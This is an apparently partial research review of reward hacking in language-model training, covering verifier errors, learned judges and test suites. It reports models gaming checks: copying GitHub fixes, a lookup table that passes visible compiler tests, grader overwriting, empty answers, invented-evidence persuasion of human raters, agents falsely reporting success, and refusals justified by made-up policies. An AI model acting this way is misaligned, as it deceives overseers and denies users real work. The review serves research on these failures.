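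Some models pass coding tests by looking up the answer. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The copied patches did fix the software, so they are false positives only if the test is meant to show whether the model can find the fix by itself.

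Limited test coverage can be more misleading for larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, ranging from a reader for a simple data format to the core of an operating system. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test might require all three in one query.

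Most agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only part of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, but some of it may only reflect how hard the task is. In many of the failing programs, features worked alone but broke in combination. The researchers attribute this to agents building one feature at a time to pass the tests, not to deliberate cheating. Showing agents tests of combined features reduced the gap for the database from 35 points to 9. But it increased the gap by 25 points for a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, and hardly changed it on several other tasks.

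Deliberate exploits were rare, but one of them supports premise 5. An agent building the C compiler wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised each visible test program and returned a stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. Evidently, it was easier for the agent to reach 97% with a table than with a real compiler.

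Zhao's stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, which seems to contradict the prediction that a system will game a check weaker than itself. But Rajan's stronger attacker found more exploits. Greater capability may make both exploits and real solutions easier to reach, which would explain both results. Rajan asked for exploits, whereas Zhao's agents were asked to build a program, and the stronger ones succeeded more often.

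### When weak tests do little harm

Most of these studies examined finished models, so they can't show whether training on weak tests teaches models to game them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 of the short programming exercises from MBPP. Some copies of the model earned rewards from the original tests, about three per exercise, and others from a newer set of about 105 per exercise. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang recorded the main criteria in advance, so they couldn't be chosen to fit the results.

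The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on exercises that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. Both groups scored higher than the untrained model. False positives stayed at about 15% of the rewarded programs throughout training. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in that share, although the data for one of them could not rule out a modest rise.

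About half of the false positives contained real bugs. Most of the others failed for other reasons, such as mistakes in the newer tests or time limits. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching new ones. On the exercise with the largest group of persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, which suggests the model had not settled on a trick. GRPO also did little to favor wrong programs, because a correct program and a wrong one that both passed in the same group of attempts earned the same reward.

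A measurement taken before training predicted which exercises would produce the most false positives. Zhang generated 16 programs per exercise with the untrained model and recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. Exercises that ranked high on this measure also tended to rank high on false positives during training, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Developers can therefore grade some verifiers in advance, as the argument requires. But this method finds only errors that the untrained model already makes, so it could miss an exploit that the model discovers later.

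Zhang's result is evidence against the idea that any unsound check will lead to gaming. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the exercises were short, so the result doesn't show that weak tests are safe for more capable systems.

There is also some evidence that weak tests do harm. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that accuracy on separate test problems dropped suddenly midway through training when the training data included added coding problems whose tests accepted wrong programs. But the added data was unfiltered, so the new problems may have differed in other ways. Zhang's experiment isolates the effect of the tests better because the two groups trained on the same exercises.

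Letting a model alter the grader can do far more damage. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models don't always learn this. In Countdown-Code, another experiment where models could overwrite the test, only two of eight learned to do it without first seeing examples. Overwriting the grader works on every problem, whereas a bug that slips past three tests usually works on only one. That may be why training increased tampering in the Phi-4-mini study but didn't increase bugs in Zhang's.

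Gupta and Joshi found no published studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents that work on whole software projects. Rajan shows that the data for such training contains wrong fixes, but not how much harm they do.

### Large programs built against tests

Tests can support much useful work despite these weaknesses. A large example is Jarred Sumner's July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. A port also has the original code as a guide, which shows what the new version should do even in situations that no test covers.

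Zeng and colleagues use this advantage in their tasks for moving old programs to newer software. Their graders replay hidden recordings of the original program's behaviour and compare the new version with them. The graders also check that the agent has adopted the new software, because one attack had passed part of the check by turning off warnings about outdated features.

A stricter grader doesn't guarantee success. Each task in *Multi-step SWE* requires 5 to 15 successive changes to the same program. Across all tasks, the strongest of nine models completed every step in only 18.5% of attempts. When agents failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

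Zhao and colleagues describe another large project, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler. The model worked entirely against a test suite of more than 900 C programs that engineers use to check commercial compilers, and the finished compiler passes all of them. People also supervised the work continuously, so they could have noticed if the code looked up stored answers instead of compiling the programs, even if every test passed.

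## Does it hold where a learned judge decides?

Test suites can't check essays, medical advice or research proposals. To train models on such work, developers use a learned judge, a model whose verdict on each answer becomes the reward. They rely on the accuracy gap, hoping that a model can judge an answer better than it can write one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, note that such judges often agree with people more than 80% of the time.

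The verdict can take several forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. Training then pushes that number up. Developers can also ask an ordinary language model to grade each answer, say from 0 to 9. Or they can give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular question. The judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and

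reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric has 5 points for giving a dose by body weight, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for not recommending aspirin. An answer that gives the dose but doesn't explain when to see a doctor and never mentions aspirin earns 7 points out of 10, a reward of 0.7.

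A learned judge gives a score to any text, including text unlike what its developers tested it on. Its errors often depend on features such as length or a confident tone, which a model can add to an answer on any subject. If padding raises the score slightly, padded attempts score above their group's average, and training makes padding more common.

### A score that rises and then falls

Measuring this effect properly would require people to judge huge numbers of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which they used to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as judges, optimised a language model against each judge, and also scored the results with the gold model.

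Both scores rose at first. With more optimisation, the small judge's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. One method of optimisation was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest. There the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α reflects how much the judge's choices improve real quality at the start, and β how quickly its errors cancel that gain. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height, which is α²/4β. The team chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers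 per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a similar curve, *d*(α − β log *d*).

Ordinary random error would not produce the fall. Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus unrelated noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. True quality then rises half as much as the score, so pushing the score higher keeps improving the answers. Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall that either the noise has a different shape or something other than noise causes it, such as judges becoming unreliable on unusual answers.

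Larger judges and more training data both raised the gold score the model could reach. A six-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point, and it did not exploit the judge more. This counts against a simple reading of premise 4, that a more capable system should game the same judge more, although the main comparison covered only two sizes. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the team warn that this may depend on the settings.

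The curve also appears in methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so developers still cannot calculate the peak from the size of their data set.

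### Judges with an answer key

Comparing an answer with a reference solution should be much easier than judging an essay. Zhao's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using a 72-billion-parameter judge from the same family. The judge received the question, the model's answer and the reference answer, and its only task was to determine whether the two answers matched.

The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). On 5,000 further questions, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90% of these outputs correct.

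Testing the judge on ordinary answers would have given little warning that it accepted empty ones. On 500 ordinary answers, its agreement with people was 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Other judges also accepted empty answers. GPT-4o marked "Let's solve this problem step by step." correct on 54% of a set of school arithmetic questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet marked a single blank space correct on 58% of MATH problems. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones.

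Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, not the model's, with the key. When the team removed the question from the judge's prompt, the 72-billion-parameter judge's average false acceptance rate on the arithmetic questions fell from 88% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so this explanation is at best partial.

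The check in this experiment took far less work than solving the problems, and the judge was about ten times the size of the system it judged. Premise 4 therefore predicted this gaming only if "weaker" means the system can trigger the judge's errors, not that the judge is less capable overall. The result fits premise 5 well, since writing two words is easier than solving a problem.

A learned judge with the answer key can still improve training. Huang and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*) combined a rule-based program with a small language model that rechecked only the answers the program rejected. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the program alone and to 57.3 with the combination. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found a benefit, and using a strong model as the verifier mattered most where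 answers were harder to check.

Huang's team then tried to improve the small judge by training it on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts. Among the answers that the program had rejected, the judge now recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. But after the model had trained against this judge for about 450 rounds, the model's reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers dropped steeply. The model had learned to submit a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. Its best benchmark average was 55.6, lower than with the untrained judge.

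The untrained judge had similar weaknesses. It accepted 24% of the empty symbols the researchers submitted, but the model being trained never learned to exploit this. The researchers suggest that the model was not strong enough to find the weakness. Another judge, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

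### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

Open-ended questions have no single answer to compare with, and a rubric can fail in two ways. The judge may misapply it, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

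Every 25 steps, the team calculated the weighted share of criteria the judge had just begun to credit that all three panel models rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts before training that wrongly gave credit, medicine | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Verdicts before training that wrongly gave credit, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
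| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the model was newly learning by the end earned it undeserved credit. Model size again made little difference. In medicine, the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters both started near 39% and rose by similar amounts.

Mahmoud's team found no single trick like the stock opening. In 36% of the wrongful credits, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole. For example, a criterion might ask for a drug and its maximum dose, and the answer might name only the drug. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in the rest it accepted a related point in place of the right one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during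 training. The model seems to have learned to produce more of the answers that judges of this kind already misread.

The weak judge's score did not show when to stop training, because it was still rising at or near the end of every run. The team found a signal by having the model answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measuring the difference in how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. This difference should shrink as a model learns the rubric's criteria in training. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The proof by Moya's team rules out only guaranteed detection, so it is consistent with a signal that worked in four runs.

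The second kind of failure appeared even with the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

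The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the judge to confirm that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing what a good answer about a disease should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. During training, the answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

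This is a specification error, though a stronger judge reduced the damage. In science, the rubric-free rating of overall quality fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

The evidence from Mahmoud's team is limited because they ran each set-up only once and showed that longer answers and lower quality occurred together, but not that the rubrics' imbalance was the cause. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies what triggers gaming more directly, by planting known biases in a judge. Another limit is that the panel consisted of models. Its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but that comparison used ordinary answers, and the judge in Zhao's experiment had passed a similar test.

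### When the gold judge is fooled too

A panel of stronger models is useful only if it does not share the training judge's blind spots. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the stronger judge did share them. Their gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, used these as judges to train three other language models, and had the gold judge grade the results.

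Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Every model trained against them showed the pattern Gao's team had found, with the judge's score climbing towards 9 while the gold score eventually fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving one of these judges rubrics written by the gold judge did not help.

Other judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Models trained against these judges also earned increasingly high scores from the gold judge, improving slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. Based on the scores alone, reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

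The researchers then read the outputs of one of these models, based on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words on the habits that lead to success, the model refused and wrote that platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had requested. All 100 outputs they inspected used the same strategy. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still gave these outputs high scores.

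The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8%. This model inserted false end-of-text markers and extended the user's request with requirements that its own answer met.

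An eight-billion-parameter model had therefore found an exploit that worked against two much stronger judges. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers again predicted poorly how training would go. The immediate-scoring judge with rubrics scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3, but training against them had very different results.

This result weakens much of the other evidence about learned judges, both favourable and unfavourable. When a gold model's score falls, something has probably gone wrong, but when it rises, the answers may have improved or the gold model may have the same weakness as the judge. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by calculating the true reward exactly, as Arunkumar and colleagues did for their access-control programs. In their experiment, the verifier that ignored superfluous features lowered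 the true reward in every repeat. The true reward for an essay can't be calculated exactly, so somebody has to read the essay to judge whether it improved.

### People as judges

Human checkers can also be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They trained the models with common RLHF methods and had people check answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

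The rewards for the questions came from reward models based on human judgements. For the programs, the researchers had observed that people checking code typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the collection.

After training, the share of answers people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but the share that were correct barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The model learned to support wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Its programs became harder to read, and the faulty ones more often passed the tests people wrote.

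The models learned to satisfy automatic stand-ins for human judgement and never received these people's verdicts during training, yet what they learned also worked on people. This is stronger evidence than a disagreement between two models, because the correct answers were known. But the models are old, and the checkers had only three minutes to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, while the people who established the correct answers had no time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters have too little time, which is common in practice, but not how careful experts would have done.

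### Better answers or closer copies?

Imperfect judges have also produced real gains. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported gains in medicine and science from training with rubrics. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported that checklists improved how well models follow instructions.

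These results are compatible with the failures, because Gao's curves rise before they fall, so a developer who stops in time keeps the improvement. Mahmoud's team also tested their medical models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Training with an unsound judge can evidently improve a model, at least as measured by another rubric.

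That standard matters because a test with its own rubric may reward the same habits that the training rewarded. In HealthBench, 76% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something. The panel also preferred the original model's answers to HealthBench prompts once the rubrics were removed.

Even a real gain may not be a discovery. To write a rubric, someone must already know what a good answer contains. Mahmoud's team used rubrics from RubricHub, which generates them from reference answers. A model that earns more reward under such a rubric has learned to include more of what the reference answers contain. This helps a patient who wants the advice a good doctor would give, but it is closer to imitation than to a discovery like AlphaGo's Move 37. A correct and useful point that is missing from the reference answer gets no reward, so the check is incomplete as well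 as unsound.

Criteria that describe a property but leave the content open allow more room for discovery. A checklist might require a poem to have 14 lines and never use the word "love", and a model has to find its own way to meet both conditions. But a simple program could check those conditions. Only the poem's quality needs a judge, and a developer who rewards quality is again relying on the judge's taste. To tell discovery from imitation, researchers would need to find correct or valuable content in the trained model's answers that was missing from the references, the rubrics and the original model's answers. They would also need people to confirm its value without knowing which model wrote it.

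### Research without an answer key

Research is the hardest case for a learned judge, because no reference answer can contain a new finding. A rubric can require a clear hypothesis, a suitable comparison and an honest account of the limitations, but a paper can have all three and still be wrong or pointless.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both results.

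This division is roughly what we would expect from the argument. An agent can check whether its code runs and its experiments finish, and developers can train it on such checks. Judging whether the experiments answer the question takes someone who knows the field. But there are only two cases, and researchers who have spent months on a problem may be hard to satisfy with a different approach. The agents also were not being trained on the authors' verdicts, so their failure to do the intended task is not evidence of gaming.

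To train agents on whole research projects, developers would need a judge that rejects what such authors reject, and there is some reason to doubt that current judges would. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work on training AI "co-scientists" with rubrics, which raised the concern that gains measured by a model's own grading may disappear under a stronger evaluator. The original authors are probably better judges, but each verdict takes an expert's time. A system that learned only from their verdicts would get far fewer scored attempts than AlphaZero or AlphaProof had, and premise 2 depends on having many.

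## Why are some weak checks gamed and others not?

Zhang's weak test suites accepted many wrong programs, yet models trained on them did about as well on new exercises as models trained on much stronger tests. Zhao's judge agreed with people nearly as often as GPT-4o did, but the model trained against it stopped answering questions. Someone comparing error rates beforehand would probably have expected models to game Zhang's tests rather than Zhao's judge.

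What matters more, as Gupta and Joshi found, is whether the system in training can find an error and repeat it.

Some weak checks are gamed and others are not because verifiers with the same error rate can make either random or consistent errors. Suppose one verifier accepts any wrong answer at random 1% of the time. No wrong answer then earns more than 1% of the full reward on average, however often the system repeats it. Suppose another verifier always accepts the same 1% of wrong answers. Those answers earn the full reward every time. Someone who picks from a pile of accepted answers is equally likely to get a wrong one with either verifier, but a system in training can shift towards the wrong answers that always pass.

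### Random errors

For random errors there is a simple measure of how useful a verifier is. If *T* is again the chance that it accepts a correct answer and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, Youden's *J* is

*J* = *T* − *f*

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, and one that ignores the answer has a *J* of 0. A negative *J* means wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.7. A correct answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so training should still favour correct answers.

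Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem. Let *w* be the share of attempts that are wrong, η the speed of training and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

rate of change of *w* = −η (*J*/σ) [*w*(1 − *w*)]²

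Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of training. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is 0, training has no direction. The term in square brackets is largest when half the attempts are wrong and tiny when nearly all are wrong, which is why learning starts slowly on hard problems.

A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 70% of wrong ones would be nearly useless for resampling on a hard problem. Yet the theory predicts that training with it would eventually lead to the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, only later. Rad and colleagues sum this up by saying that noise changes how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. The prediction is weaker if developers also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, because the penalty and the reward then balance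 at a level of accuracy that is lower when *J* is lower.

To test the theory, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| *J* | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
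| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy moved in the predicted direction in every row. The noisy runs had not caught up when training ended at 1,410 steps, so it is still unclear whether noise changes the final accuracy. The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 also ended at different accuracies, because false positives lowered accuracy more than false negatives did.

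Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that training tolerated more incorrect test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming exercises and, at each step, reversed every test result for every attempt at a randomly chosen share of the problems. With accurate tests, the model's average score late in training was 0.890. The score stayed within one percentage point of this when results were reversed on up to 20% of problems, and was two points lower at 30%. It dropped substantially at 40%.

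Arithmetic explains much of this. Reversing all the verdicts on a problem makes training push in exactly the wrong direction for that problem. If this happens one time in five, the wrong push cancels one of the four right ones, leaving 60% of the original signal. Errors in individual verdicts seem to do more harm, because they scramble the comparison between attempts. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing 10% of whole groups of attempts, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

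Plesner and colleagues do not derive a safe error rate from these figures. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Tolerance for noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though *J* is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts slower learning.

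These experiments also drew new errors each time the model was given a problem, so a wrong answer that passed once was no more likely to pass again than any other wrong answer. Real verifiers rarely work this way. A test suite with no negative inputs, for example, will accept the same faulty program every time. Plesner's team also tried language models as judges that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the best score was 0.871. With a judge of four billion, it was 0.704, and the true score then declined while the judge's rewards rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs they received, so the smaller judge's problem may have been the wrong programs it accepted, but the team ran each judge only once and did not establish the cause.

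### "Certainly" and "python"

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied repeatable verifier errors by introducing them deliberately. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Because a program could compute every answer, the team could build a perfect verifier, add one fault to it and track the true reward throughout. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps, with four attempts at each question.

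Some faults were random, while others had a trigger, a feature of the answer that always produced the error. One verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", another accepted any containing "python", and a third accepted any number within 10% of the right one. The team also planted false negatives, such as a verifier that rejected correct answers if they used a common formatting mark.

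| Verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts numbers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

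A verifier that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers did little damage. When a verifier accepted a single word, Qwen lost more than 20 points in one case and nearly all its accuracy in the other.

The models learned a whole way of responding that went with the rewarded word, rather than just inserting the word into their usual answers. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then usually did the sum properly. The opening doesn't interfere with arithmetic, so the model could learn both. But once nearly every response began that way, nearly every response passed, which left little to learn from, and accuracy stopped rising.

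With "python", the model wrote a short program and made up the output, since it had no way to run the program. For the sum above, it gave −33.054. Every such response earned full reward, so training replaced working arithmetic with invented results. But Shao's team found that Qwen2.5-Math was more accurate when it reasoned in code, so the same kind of reward would presumably have done less harm to that model.

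Youden's *J* does not predict this collapse. The "python" verifier accepts every correct answer, so *T* is 1 and *J* is 1 − *f*, which can never be negative. At the start, *J* was well above 0 because few wrong answers contained the word. The theory for random errors therefore predicts learning, but accuracy fell almost to zero. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but under this verifier those containing the word were certain to pass.

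### How common and how compatible

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They scored each of the model's attempts against the truth and compared that score with the scores of the other attempts at the same question, as GRPO does. The conditional advantage is the average of these comparisons over the attempts that contain the trigger.

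Suppose two of four attempts are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the true reward are then both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1. If the trigger appears only in one of the wrong attempts, its conditional advantage on this question is −1. If it appears in one correct and one wrong attempt, its conditional advantage is 0. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the model's other responses.

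The team then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training a separate model for each. Four of the phrases show how conditional advantage combines with how often a phrase appears before training.

| Rewarded phrase | Attempts containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
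| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat those instructions over and over without answering. "Let me verify" had about as negative a conditional advantage at the start but was half as common, and the model learned to do the sums without using it. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage belong to ordinary worked solutions, such as "add 776.7711 to the result". Rewarding them led to a plateau whether they started out common or rare.

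Sampling may explain why the rare, unhelpful phrase disappeared. If attempts are independent, a phrase found in 5.9% of them appears in about 22% of groups of four, compared with 42% for a phrase found in 12.8%. In every other group, the verifier is accurate and training reinforces whatever makes answers correct. Training on those groups makes a phrase that goes with wrong answers less common, and if the phrase starts out rare enough, it may vanish before the reward for using it can make it more common.

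Egashira's team measured a trigger's starting frequency and conditional advantage before training began. These roughly correspond to hack bias and leakage in the analysis by Moya's team.

They also showed that a verifier with a lower error rate can produce worse results. The verifiers that accepted approximate numbers normally accepted them both above and below the right answer. When the team limited a verifier to one side, it accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the remaining errors all pulled the model's estimates in the same direction.

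The exploit's reliability also mattered. When "python" triggered acceptance only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen run began to collapse and then recovered. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word, and training went almost as well as with an accurate verifier. A plausible reason is that a response with the trigger then earned about 0.5 on average, while honest attempts earned only 0.2 at first but could earn far more as the model improved.

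Some verifier errors are systematic but hard for a model to exploit reliably. In one test, the verifier accepted any response whose length fell in a certain range. Most models never learned to hit the range reliably, and the flaw only slowed training. Wrong entries in an answer key are hard to exploit because each one helps with a single question and teaches no general trick. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on wrong answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered its average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. The bugs that Zhang's weak tests let through also seem to offer no trick that works across questions.

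When a verifier wrongly rejected correct answers, it did little lasting harm if the model could learn to avoid the rejections. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every response in English, so almost no correct answer passed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic as usual. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the program that detected the language. This got around the language check, but OLMo's answers still had to be correct to earn the reward.

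The team chose the triggers themselves, which is the obvious weakness of this work. Real verifiers may have many faults at once, and nobody lists them in advance. The task was also simple arithmetic. Still, the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses appeared when the main experiments were repeated with different random seeds and with the larger OLMo3-32B.

### Grading the verifier in advance

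The access-control experiments by Arunkumar and colleagues are closer to practice because they used faulty verifiers with shortcuts that developers actually take. Before training, the team audited each verifier to measure its selection error, which is the chance that it picks the worse of two explanations.

Selection error alone predicted gaming poorly. The verifier with the highest selection error, 0.504, checked only whether the model stated the right decision. It ranked explanations no better than chance, but the model did not game it. Nearly every attempt passed, so training had almost no signal, and the true reward changed little, from 0.731 to 0.714.

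Two verifiers had almost equal selection errors, but the model gamed only one of them. The first, with an error of 0.132, rewarded explanations for citing the relevant features and didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model padded its explanations, as it did with the similar verifier described earlier, and the verifier's score reached 0.974 while the true reward fell to 0.692. The second, with an error of 0.143, misread each of ten features at random 15% of the time, so it got at least one feature wrong in about 80% of explanations. The true reward fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, but the model did not pad its explanations, and the verifier's score fell even further than the true reward.

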